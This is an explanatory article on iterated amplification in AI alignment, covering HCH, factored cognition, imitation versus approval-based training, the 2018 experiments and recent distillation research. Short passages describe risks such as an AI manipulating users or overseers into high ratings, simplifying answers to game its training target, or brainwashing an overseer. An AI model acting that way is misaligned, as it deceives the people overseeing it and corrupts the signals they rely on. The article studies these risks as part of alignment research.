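# Imitation, approval and reward in iterated amplification: training targets and task decomposition

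## What is iterated amplification, and what does it leave open?

Iterated amplification is a family of methods for training an artificial intelligence (AI) system on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge unaided. A person works on a problem with help from several copies of the current AI. If that team does better than one copy could alone, its work can be used to train the next version of the AI. Copies of that version then help the person in the next round. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed the idea and developed it in a series of online essays. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a concrete training procedure.

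A learning system needs a training signal, such as a label, a score or a demonstration, and iterated amplification is meant for tasks where one is hard to get. For some tasks a program can supply the signal, as when a few lines of code check who won a game of Go. For others a person can, by labeling an image or steering a robot. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train AI on the remaining tasks, which they describe as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can show an AI how to do these tasks well or reliably grade its attempts. Waiting for real results is possible but slow, and in their example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, each new data point takes ten years.

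Developers usually train instead on a measurable proxy that tends to correlate with what people want. For example, user satisfaction might stand in for long-term benefit to society. But an AI that optimizes hard for satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The missing training signal therefore matters for safety as well as performance.

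### One round of the loop

Three symbols recur in what follows. H is the overseer, the person who divides questions, combines answers or judges them (in practice a model trained to predict that person often stands in). M is the AI in training. Amp(M), a notation from Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, is the amplified overseer: H working on a question with access to M. In its simplest form, one round goes like this:

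1. H receives a question and divides it into subquestions.
2. Separate copies of M answer the subquestions.
3. H reads the answers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train M on the result, so that M alone learns to do quickly what the team did slowly. This step is distillation.

Then the round starts again with the improved model. Written as a formula, Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amp(Mₙ)).

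At the start, M's output is noise, so it doesn't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and M learns to copy those answers. H can then hand easy questions to M, which lets H answer slightly harder ones, and M learns those too. M's training target keeps changing, because every improvement in M also improves Amp(M). *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of the plan, compares the process to taking two steps forward and one step back, because the distilled model is weaker than the team it learned from but stronger than the model before it.

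The team that M imitates grows quickly. Suppose that H always asks three subquestions and that M copies perfectly. The first model imitates one person. The second imitates a person with three such helpers, or four people, and the third imitates 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. The tenth imitates 29,524. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes describes this growth as a tree that gets one level deeper each time.

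### How many pineapples are there in Denmark?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses this question to show how the division works. Hardly anyone knows the answer, and counting isn't practical, but H can make a Fermi estimate, a rough figure built from guesses at simpler quantities. The three subquestions below come from the paper, but the answers are made up.

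- What is the population of Denmark? One copy of M answers 6 million.
- How many pineapples does the average Dane consume per year? Another copy answers 2.
- How long are pineapples stored? A third copy answers two weeks, or 1/26 of a year.

H multiplies 6 million by 2 and gets 12 million pineapples passing through the country each year. If each one spends 1/26 of a year there, the number present at any moment is 12 million divided by 26, or about 460,000.

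A few rounds earlier, M may not have been able to supply the 2. H would then have treated consumption as a separate question and asked what share of Danes buy pineapples (a quarter, say) and how many a typical buyer eats in a year (eight). A quarter of eight is 2. Once M has trained on that answer and many like it, it can give the figure directly, and H no longer sees the working. In the same way, the 460,000 now becomes one training example among thousands, and a later M can produce such an estimate in a single step. H can then use it as part of a bigger question, such as how much cold storage Danish fruit importers need.

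This process has no answer key. H decides whether tinned pineapple counts and whether two weeks sounds right. Christiano and colleagues say that, in general, the standard for a good answer exists only in how the human combines the pieces, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. They want M to learn that standard while it is learning to be competent. However, M can also learn mistakes. If the second copy had answered 20, H would have arrived at 4.6 million, and unless H noticed the error, M would have learned that answer.

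### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

If the developers ran the loop forever and M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, M would answer every question exactly as H would with M's help, so M = Amp(M). Expanding that equation gives an imaginary tree in which a person can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". According to Hubinger, reaching HCH by training would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time. Nobody will therefore build it, but it is useful because people can reason about whether such a tree would be wise, safe or able to solve a given problem.

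HCH comes in two forms. In weak HCH, people exchange only a text question and a text answer. If H hears that the average Dane eats two pineapples a year and wonders whether that includes tinned ones, H cannot ask the same helper. H has to explain everything again to a new copy who remembers nothing. Strong HCH allows follow-up questions. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up thinking, explains the mechanism. Each message to a helper returns a reply and a pointer to that helper's new state. H can send another message to that state later, or pass the pointer to someone else, who can then question the same helper. Pointers can also refer to data, so a person can direct the sorting of a million-item list without having to read it. Zhu adds a shared external memory to the description of strong HCH, and warns that most people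 use "HCH" to mean the weak form, while Christiano by then meant the strong one.

HCH describes what a perfectly trained imitator would answer, not how a real M would reach its answers. Christiano and colleagues treat the tree of subquestions as a temporary aid to training, and they expect M to learn shortcuts that handle a problem as a whole.

Whether the tree would work well depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which says that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small part of the problem. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes and hopes that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of this work will be enough.

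That is a strong claim, supported mostly by examples. Zhu argues that even work on a difficult mathematics problem can be divided more than one would expect, into listing approaches, trying each one, and starting over on any new problem that turns up. Another example is that a tree of people could reproduce the work of a company, since a company is made up of teams of teams. This comparison is weaker than it seems, at least for weak HCH, because employees carry months of context from one task to the next and the people in the tree carry none. Translation is harder to divide. People translate largely by feel, and Zhu reports Christiano's view that at some point one probably has to rely on statistical regularities that nobody can break down further. The 2018 experiments are not evidence for the claim, because a hand-written program divided the tasks.

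To get started, Christiano and colleagues only need H and several copies of M to do better together than one copy of M. The collaboration can be inefficient, the copies can work one after another, and the team has no internal politics to manage. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, M can learn from them. This is a good argument about a single round, but the loop needs a gain in every round, and each gain must be larger than the loss in distillation. If the team stops doing better than its members at some level of difficulty, M gets stuck at that level.

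### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed to DeepMind's Go program as a working example of slow improvement followed by fast imitation. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests promising moves. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, guided by the network. Training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target. AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, works the same way. The general method is called expert iteration. In iterated amplification, M takes the place of the network, and H with the copies of M takes the place of the search.

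Iterated amplification has no counterpart to the score in Go. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides play at random, so the search always has an objective result to work from, while H has only H's own judgment. OpenAI summarizes the difference by saying that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one up. In the discussion under the 2017 essay, Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

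The analogy also has a gap on the safety side. Christiano hoped to find a way of improving a model that keeps it aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what its overseer wants, and then to repeat that step as AlphaGo Zero repeats its search. But AlexMennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people tend to measure a Go program on a single axis, without distinguishing its alignment from its capability. The success of AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence that the loop can make a system stronger, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the loop would keep a system aligned.

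### Three design choices

The loop is a template, and Christiano and colleagues had to settle three things before they could run it.

They chose question answering as the task, and noted that M must train on a range of questions broad enough to include the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. If M has trained only on questions about national fruit stocks, it can't help when H asks about population.

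They also had to decide how to organize the team. In their version, H asks a fixed number of subquestions, sees M's answer to each, and then writes the final answer. Strong HCH instead allows follow-up messages, and Ought also considers shared workspaces that later workers can correct.

That left the question of how M should learn from the team. They trained M to predict Amp(M)'s answers, and mentioned that one could instead use Amp(M) to define a reward for M to maximize. This choice is the training target, and it is what separates the main variants:

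- **Imitative amplification** trains M to reproduce the answers that Amp(M) gives.
- **Approval-based amplification** has M propose its own answers and trains it toward the ones that Amp(M) rates highly.
- **Recursive reward modeling**, the proposal of Leike and colleagues, fits a separate reward model to assisted human judgments of outcomes and trains the next M to maximize it.

In the Danish example, an imitative M learns to answer 460,000 because the team gave that answer. An approval-trained M proposes its own figure, and the team has to judge how good it is. H now breaks down the task of evaluating an answer rather than the task of finding one, which relies on a narrower hypothesis called factored evaluation. Leike and colleagues class both their own proposal and the imitation of expert reasoning as instances of iterated amplification, and say that both rely on some kind of decomposition.

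The name "iterated amplification" leaves the training target open. The best-known version uses imitation, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018, but they suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from Amp(M) and train M to maximize it. Zhu calls it a common misconception that Christiano's plan consists of repeated imitation. In Zhu's account, imitation mainly gives each new model a starting point, and most of the assurance that the model is aligned has to come from reinforcement learning, with the amplified overseer helping to set the reward.

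## How does imitative amplification train a model, and when does copying fail?

In imitative amplification, training makes the amplified overseer's answer to a question Q more probable when M sees Q alone. It does so by reducing a number called the loss:

L(M) = the average, over questions Q, of −log M(A | Q), where A is Amp(M)'s answer to Q.

Here M(A | Q) is the probability that M gives answer A to question Q. The loss on the question is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

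M appears twice in this formula, as the model being trained and as H's assistant. Training updates only the model in the first role, and the improved model later replaces the assistant. Christiano and colleagues made this replacement gradual by using a running average of M over about 1,000 training batches as the assistant, because early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable. Separating the roles is also meant to stop M from reducing its loss by changing the target, which it could do if it took account of its own role as assistant. Hubinger warns that a model that did this might make its answers simpler, and therefore less useful, so that the human who consults it is easier to predict.

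Once M = Amp(M), M behaves like HCH, which follows by working up from easy questions to harder ones. On questions that H answers without help, M must give H's own answers. When a question's subquestions are all of this kind, H receives the answers that other people in H's position would give, so M's answer matches that of a person with a team of people. The same reasoning applies to each further level of difficulty, so M matches a tree of people of any depth.

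This argument only works if breaking questions down eventually leads to ones H can answer without M. Suppose H instead passes a question to M unchanged and repeats the reply. Then any answer satisfies M = Amp(M), so the loss is the same for a good answer as for a bad one.

Hubinger's three conditions (unlimited data, model size and training time) come from the requirement that M predict perfectly on every possible input. With limited data, M will not have been corrected on some questions. With limited training time, M may not have learned the easy levels that the harder ones depend on. With limited size, M may be unable to represent the tree's answers, however long it trains. A real M may therefore differ from HCH, and how it differs matters, separately from whether HCH itself would be safe.

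### Four processes at once

A person can't answer the huge number of questions that M needs for training. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H′, to predict what H would do. Their system ran four processes in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with M's help, asking a fixed number of subquestions one at a time. The system stores the whole transcript, including the subquestions and M's replies.
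2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict H's subquestions and H's final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with M's help. The system stores only the question and the final answer.
4. M trains on these pairs of questions and answers.

Only the first process needs H. The researchers expected H′ to need much less data than M, because H′ learns to divide questions and combine answers and doesn't have to solve whole problems. But H′ can never stop training, because H reacts differently as M's replies improve. Early on, the replies are gibberish, and H′ learns how H reacts to gibberish.

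### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on five small algorithmic tasks. M had to apply a permutation many times, evaluate a variable in a chain of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the shortest path through a network, and find which tree in a forest contained a given point. M was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A short hand-written program took the place of H. Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased, up to 64, whenever M reached 85% accuracy on its training pairs.

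The permutation task uses a permutation σ, a rule that sends each item in a set to another. With eight items, for example, σ could send 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8 and 8 back to 1, and swap 4 and 7. The task is to find where item 1 ends up after ten applications of σ, written σ¹⁰(1). M can see the whole rule, but H can only look up where a single item goes next.

H's strategy is to halve the number of applications. For an even number, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). For an odd number, H does the same and then applies σ once more. So H proceeds like this:

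- H asks M for σ⁵(1), and M answers 8.
- H asks M for σ⁵(8), and M answers 5.
- H gives 5 as the final answer.

Counting ten steps from item 1 (3, 6, 2, 5, 8, 1, 3, 6, 2, 5) confirms it. M had learned that σ⁵(1) is 8 from an earlier stage of training. In that stage, H asked M for σ²(1), which is 6, and then for σ²(6), which is 5, and looked up that 5 goes to 8. Earlier still, H found σ²(1) without M by looking up two single steps. Five such stages reach every power up to 63.

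Mistakes accumulate from one level to the next, because H needs both replies to be right. If M got 1% of answers wrong each time it copied the team, and errors were independent, it would be right on 99% of squares and cubes but only about 73% of the powers from 32 to 63. The experiments showed a mild version of this pattern. M was always less accurate than Amp(M), and Amp(M) at each level was slightly less accurate than M at the level below.

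Even so, M learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with the same model trained directly on correct answers. It also needed far less expert input. Direct training needed tens of millions of labeled examples, while the amplified system consulted the hand-written program 6,000 times for the chains of assignments, 7,000 for the permutation task and 24,000 for shortest paths, with the other tasks falling within that range. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because producing one training answer meant running M and H′ between three and ten times. To keep this from delaying training, the researchers generated answers on a second machine while M trained.

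The researchers list four simplifications in their experiments. A program divided the questions, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn the messier ways people would divide them. Every task had a known correct answer, which made progress easy to measure. M copied answers instead of learning a reward, and the researchers could start from a ready-made set of questions.

A fifth limit is that the experiments never tested what happens when the amplified overseer knows more than M can learn. In the comparison with direct training, M could learn each task from correct answers, so it had enough capacity to learn everything the overseer knew.

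### The robot that copies by failing

In *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay on AI control, Paul Christiano describes a problem with training an AI to copy people. People and machines have different abilities, so a machine will rarely be able to copy a person exactly. Copying is still appealing because a "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and does that, won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. The user's limited skill doesn't rule out this approach, because the AI can copy a person who has AI help, which is the idea behind imitative amplification.

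In Christiano's example, a person stacking blocks succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly.

The most accurate copy of the person is a robot that fails every time, because the person also fails in 5% of attempts. A robot that stacks slowly matches none of the person's attempts, because the person never takes ten seconds. An observer guessing whether a person or a robot made a given attempt would be right 97.5% of the time with the failing robot and 100% of the time with the slow one. The user wants a slow, successful stack, but no demonstration contains one.

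Imitative amplification makes this situation likely, because the team that M has to imitate grows with every round while M's size stays the same. Suppose a very large team answers a hard engineering question with a long, correct analysis 95% of the time, and otherwise writes that it could not answer the question. An M that can't produce the analysis can still copy the admission of failure perfectly. Or it might learn the analysis's length, layout and tone, which account for most of the words, and get the conclusion wrong. That would be worse, because it would be harder for H to notice.

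The safety argument for copying also weakens when the copy is inexact. Christiano concludes that there is no guarantee an inexact copy will do only what its user would do. Its behavior depends on how it approximates an objective it can't meet.

### Three replies

The most obvious response is to have the robot maximize an objective instead of copying. It could pursue the goal the person seems to have, or a rater could score how well each action carries out the intended behavior. A slow stack would then earn a good score. Approval-based amplification takes this approach. Christiano called it a sensible response and the only one researchers understood at the time, but he also wanted to avoid the problems of maximizing a score.

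A second reply keeps the copying but changes what the human demonstrates. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur both attempt a task, and a second AI, Eva, guesses which of them produced each result. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would learn to take ten seconds to stack the blocks, and Arthur could then copy a successful attempt. Only Hugh optimizes for consequences in the world, by choosing how to do the task.

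Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives another case, in which Arthur learns a video game but can't learn to collect a certain star. Eva notices that only humans collect stars, so Arthur may keep trying and failing to collect them and finish with very few points, although it could have scored as well as Hugh in other ways. If Hugh inspects Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, the rule no longer works and Arthur can learn something useful. Christiano adds that researchers already do this informally when they choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can manage.

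With meeting halfway, Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in a way that Eva can't tell apart, which may leave him much less capable than either player could be alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur can't learn to move at all. Hugh must also understand which behavior would let Eva identify him as the human, and he may need help from other AI systems to do so.

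The computer engineer Wei Dai made a third proposal, specifically for amplification. The overseer could simplify its teaching, as an adult does for a child. It would make the material gradually harder, back off when M stopped learning, and then look for another way to improve M's performance that M could absorb. This requires a way to measure whether M is improving at the task as well as at copying, and we lack such a measure for tasks beyond human scale.

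Recent work has applied versions of these ideas to language models. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that models learn badly from expert solutions to hard problems, because experts write for human readers and leave gaps in the reasoning. Their method rewrites each solution as a detailed chain of steps in the model's own style. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, it raised the share of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31%. The teacher's role in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) is closer to Hugh's. The teacher has information that the student lacks, and it trains to earn a high reward while staying close to what the student would do.

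All this helps when M can do the task but not in the overseer's way. If M can't do the task at all, changing the demonstrations won't help, and the overseer can only set an easier task.

### Two ways to measure a bad copy

How a model fails also depends on how training measures its mismatch with the teacher. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. The teacher, which is the amplified overseer, gives answer a with probability t(a), and M gives it with probability m(a).

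- Forward KL is the sum over all answers of t(a) · log(t(a)/m(a)). It is large when M almost never gives an answer that the overseer often gives.
- Reverse KL is the sum of m(a) · log(m(a)/t(a)). It is large when M often gives an answer that the overseer almost never gives.

If M can match the overseer exactly, both are zero and the choice hardly matters. It matters when M is too small to do this. Suppose the overseer knows two good answers to a question and gives them equally often, but M has the capacity to learn only one. M can specialize in one, or attempt both and produce nonsense much of the time.

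| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified overseer | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| M attempts both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| M specializes | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Training on forward KL leads to the model that produces nonsense 40% of the time, because forward KL heavily penalizes the model that specializes for missing the second answer. Training on reverse KL leads to the model that specializes, which is better for most purposes.

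The 2018 experiments trained the model on sampled answers, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026) note in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. They proved that, for a model with the usual kind of output layer, once training has settled, the model's average entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up too uncertain, and puts some of its probability on things the teacher would never write. A form of this equation held closely when they tested it on the OLMo 2 family of language models.

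Switching to reverse KL doesn't help in the robot example, however. A robot that always fails has a reverse KL of log(1/0.05), or about 3, from the person. For a robot that stacks slowly, reverse KL is infinite because the person never stacks slowly. Forward KL is infinite for both robots, and if each had some tiny chance of a three-second stack, forward KL would also be lower for the robot that fails. Reverse KL is useful when M can reproduce at least one of the overseer's good answers, but when M's best answer is one the overseer would never give, both directions favor the useless copy.

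### When a better teacher doesn't help

Developers of language models often train small models on larger ones, so they meet the capacity problem in practice. Many now use on-policy distillation. The small model (the student) writes its own answer, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) the large model (the teacher) supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces the mismatch between the two models' probabilities, usually measured by reverse KL. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes, and not only from text the teacher wrote. The Qwen3 team adopted the method in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab repeated their recipe that year with a fraction of the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

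This form of copying is closer to the "maximize instead" reply than it looks. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that on-policy training with reverse KL is equivalent to a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In effect, the student earns a reward for each token that rises with the probability the teacher gives it and falls with the probability the student gave it. But the reward does not depend on how good the answer is, so the robot would still earn nothing for stacking slowly.

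Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of KL direction from the effect of who writes the training text. They distilled Qwen3 models of three sizes into a student with 0.6 billion parameters. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made a difference two to three times smaller. In a simplified mathematical model, reverse KL switches from narrowing the student's output to spreading it out once the gap to the teacher is too large, but they didn't see this on average in real language models. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) does report that learning from reverse KL becomes unstable when teacher and student differ greatly. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) proposes using reverse KL where the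 teacher's predictions are confident and some forward KL where they are uncertain.

A student can fail to copy a teacher for reasons other than its size, because training may miss a good small student even when one exists. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, proved this with an example of two possible students. One is almost perfect but would do badly in a situation it hardly ever reaches. The other is poor and reaches that situation all the time. If training starts from the poor student, all the evidence comes from that student's attempts, so the good student looks worse and training can stay with the poor one indefinitely. The remedy is to give less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely get into by itself.

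Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support the same conclusion in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a student model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using two teachers. One was a version of the student improved by reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to that teacher. The other teacher had 7 billion parameters and slightly better scores, but the student learned nothing from it. In a further test, the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher and lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning.

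This looks like a capacity gap, but the student was certainly large enough to represent a teacher of its own size and design. Li and colleagues instead argue that a teacher must reason in a similar style to the student and know something the student hasn't learned. A separate experiment supports the point about style. When they first trained a student on 200,000 answers from a teacher that had worked poorly, on-policy distillation from the same teacher went much better, so at least part of the gap was a difference in habits that training could remove.

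This is mildly encouraging for iterated amplification, because M's teacher consists of copies of M and should share many of its habits. But Li and colleagues also found that teaching gets less useful as answers get longer. When the teacher took over a solution after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. The hard problems amplification is meant for would presumably need long answers.

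### Models that teach themselves

In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher copy receives extra help. Imitative amplification has the same structure, since M learns from itself plus H and other copies, but the help is different. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher receives a verified solution to the problem, and in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) it receives an expert's demonstration. Both methods rely on an outside answer, which amplification is supposed to do without.

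It's unclear whether the student learns much from this extra information. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for coding problems whose developers had trained and evaluated it on the same problems. On new problems, the method lowered three models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised the same models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

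They then examined the method from *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, using a Qwen3 model that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. The teacher reasoned at length and the student answered directly. Before training, the student scored 19.3% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. After training with a teacher that could see the correct solution, it scored 33.1%. Its score was about the same (33.2%) when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and higher (44.6%) when the teacher saw no solution. When the teacher also answered directly, the student barely improved. The subtitle of *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) calls such teachers "thinking switches".

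This is partly good news for amplification, because a model learned a lot from a slower version of itself without an answer key. But distillation is meant to teach M to do quickly what the team does slowly, and the students didn't quite learn that. Across the Qwen3 models in the study, students of a reasoning teacher learned to do the slow reasoning inside the answer, which made their answers about three to six times as long as before.

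In the closest modern counterpart to imitative amplification, the teacher follows a procedure. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, put an 8-billion-parameter model inside a "harness", a program that calls the model several times and passes the results along. For mathematics, one call makes a plan and the next carries it out. For classification, the model drafts an answer, looks up similar cases for and against it, and then decides. The harness alone raised the model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 25.6%, when it answered once, to 43.5%.

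The researchers then trained the bare model to match the model in its harness. On a test of predicting criminal charges, the bare model's score rose from 55.3 to 69.5, above the 60.2 that the original model had scored with the harness. On a test of classifying chemical reactions, it rose from 30.1% to 90.8%, compared with 79.0% for the original model with the harness. The bare model beat those harness scores partly because the teacher also received labeled cases for classification and reference solutions for mathematics during training, so the gains can't all come from the harness. It is also unclear which direction of KL the researchers used, because the paper describes its loss as reverse KL but gives the formula for forward KL.

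*D-CORE* (2026) describes a method in which a model splits a task that requires software tools into subtasks, works through them, and trains on its own combined solution. The training text includes the division into subtasks, so the model learns to divide tasks itself. Christiano and colleagues instead kept only the final answer.

These methods mostly run a single round, but iterated amplification needs many. Zucchet and Linderman found that repeating the process can remove almost all variety from the answers. Extra information makes a teacher's answers less varied, and the student copies this narrower range. If that student immediately becomes the next teacher, the range narrows again. Reverse KL made this collapse more likely. Using a teacher that slowly followed the student, as a running average, prevented it. Christiano and colleagues had used the same technique to steady their training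 in 2018.

A more basic difficulty is that amplification can stop helping the trained model. When Zhao and colleagues put their trained model back into its harness, its score fell from 69.5 to 68.4 on criminal charges and from 90.8% to 83.6% on chemical reactions. In the terms of iterated amplification, Amp(M) had become worse than M. M would have had nothing to learn from a second round with the same harness, so the overseer would have needed a new way to organize the copies before M could improve again.

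## How does training on approval differ from training on imitation?

In approval-based amplification, M writes an answer X to a question Q, and Amp(M) then answers the question "How good is answer X to question Q?" Training makes M more likely to give answers that score well. H still works with copies of M, but uses them to check M's answer. If M proposes that Denmark contains 460,000 pineapples, H might ask one copy for the country's population and another whether the estimate includes tinned fruit, and then score the answer 0.8 out of 1. The robot that stacks blocks slowly can also earn a good score this way.

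Each reward covers a single answer and depends on what H thinks of it, not on what happens after somebody acts on it. Hubinger calls this a myopic signal, because M gains nothing by setting up a better score later. The idea is still in use. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, discusses a method that trains an AI's individual actions on a human's sense of whether each one is good. Even *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), whose author expects iterated amplification to fail, defends the principle of judging a plan by the overseer's present opinion. Under this principle, a plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly even if the overseer would approve of it afterwards.

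### The update rule

William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, writes the training step using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. M samples an answer, Amp(M) scores it, and training adjusts M by an amount proportional to:

R(Q, X) · ∇ log M(X | Q)

- X is the answer that M happened to give to question Q.
- R(Q, X) is the score from Amp(M).
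- M(X | Q) is the probability that M gives this answer.
- ∇ log M(X | Q) is the gradient, the direction in which to change M's parameters so that the log of this probability rises fastest.

Imitation uses the same formula, except that the answer comes from Amp(M) instead of M and the multiplier is always 1. M therefore learns equally from everything the overseer writes, while under approval training it learns from its own attempts in proportion to how well they did.

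Developers need a method like REINFORCE, which only requires a score from H, because they can't differentiate H's opinion. A network normally learns by calculating how a small change in its output would change the loss, but nobody has a formula for how a small change in an essay would change what H thinks of it.

If all scores are positive, each update makes the sampled answer more likely, even a bad one. Better answers still gain probability on average, because they get larger increases and the probabilities must sum to 1, but the updates are noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score, equal to M's expected score on that question. If that expected score is 0.66, an answer that scores 0.70 has a multiplier of 0.04, and one that scores 0.60 has a multiplier of −0.06 and becomes less likely.

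Copies of M help H decide on the score, so the update treats the score as a fixed number. Otherwise, training could also raise the score by making M better at talking H into generous ratings.

### One word at a time

It isn't obvious why training on approval needs reinforcement learning, a question the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in the comments under Saunders's essay. Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions, where the hard part is working out which action earned a reward that came much later, but here M gives one answer and gets one score.

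Christiano replied that M has to produce its answer one word at a time. Shah then spelled out the equivalent reinforcement learning problem:

- The state is the question plus the part of the answer that M has written so far.
- An action adds a word.
- Every action earns zero, except the one that ends the answer, which earns Amp(M)'s score for the whole.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so REINFORCE multiplies every word's gradient by the same final score. Suppose M writes a 200-word proof with a mistake at word 150, and H gives it 0.2. If that score is compared with a single baseline of 0.7, all 200 words become less likely, including the 149 good ones before the mistake. M learns which words tend to appear in good proofs only over many attempts.

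A baseline that changes as the answer grows can help. Developers train a value function to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. If its prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.2 at word 150, the drop shows where the proof went wrong.

Imitation doesn't have this problem, because the overseer's answer supplies a correct next word at each of the 200 positions. It is unclear which signal is more informative overall. Hubinger notes that people generally find it easier to evaluate behavior than to produce it, so approval could be the richer signal and make training more efficient. But a powerful language model that automatically measured how far M's answer was from the overseer's could also give rich, differentiable feedback. Approval training also requires a continuing supply of ratings, because M learns from its own latest answers. In practice, a model that predicts H's ratings would provide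 them.

### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

It's hard to say whether an essay deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on his AI control blog, Christiano says that if he were the rater, his score would depend on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Small improvements should also raise the score, since otherwise the system has no incentive to make them, so ratings must be both very sensitive and very consistent.

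He proposes showing the overseer two answers from the current M, X and X′, and asking which is better. The comparison gives a number that is positive if X is better and negative if X′ is better, and it can be as crude as +1 or −1. Training uses this number in place of the score to adjust the probability of X, and treats X′ as a fixed opponent. Because M plays against itself, no second model is necessary.

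If the overseer's preferences are consistent, M learns to give the answer that beats all the others. But H might prefer one summary to a second because it is more accurate, the second to a third because it is clearer, and the third to the first because it is more complete, in which case no summary is best. Christiano points out that if training converges, it will converge to the minimax equilibrium of the game, the mix of answers that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent. In this example, M would give each summary a third of the time. He is comfortable with this because no alternative reliably outperforms any answer in the mix.

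### Three proofs

Suppose the question is how to prove a theorem. The overseer would write proof A, a long calculation, 60% of the time, and proof B, an argument by induction, 40% of the time. Proof C is three lines long and uses a trick the overseer would never think of, but it looks correct and elegant to the overseer when M shows it. The overseer scores A at 0.7, B at 0.6 and C at 0.9.

Under imitation, M learns to write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The scores have no effect because imitation training doesn't collect them. Under approval, M's average score is highest if it always writes C. The size of C's lead doesn't matter, so the result would be the same if C scored 0.71.

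M may take a while to learn to write C. Suppose it starts as a near-perfect imitator that writes A 59% of the time, B 40% and C 1%. Its average score is 0.662, so A is slightly above average, B is below, and C is far above. But because M rarely writes C, the early updates mostly move it from B to A. If M never wrote C, training would provide no evidence that the overseer likes it.

In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the model that does best on this combined target:

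new probability of X ∝ old probability of X · exp(R(X)/β)

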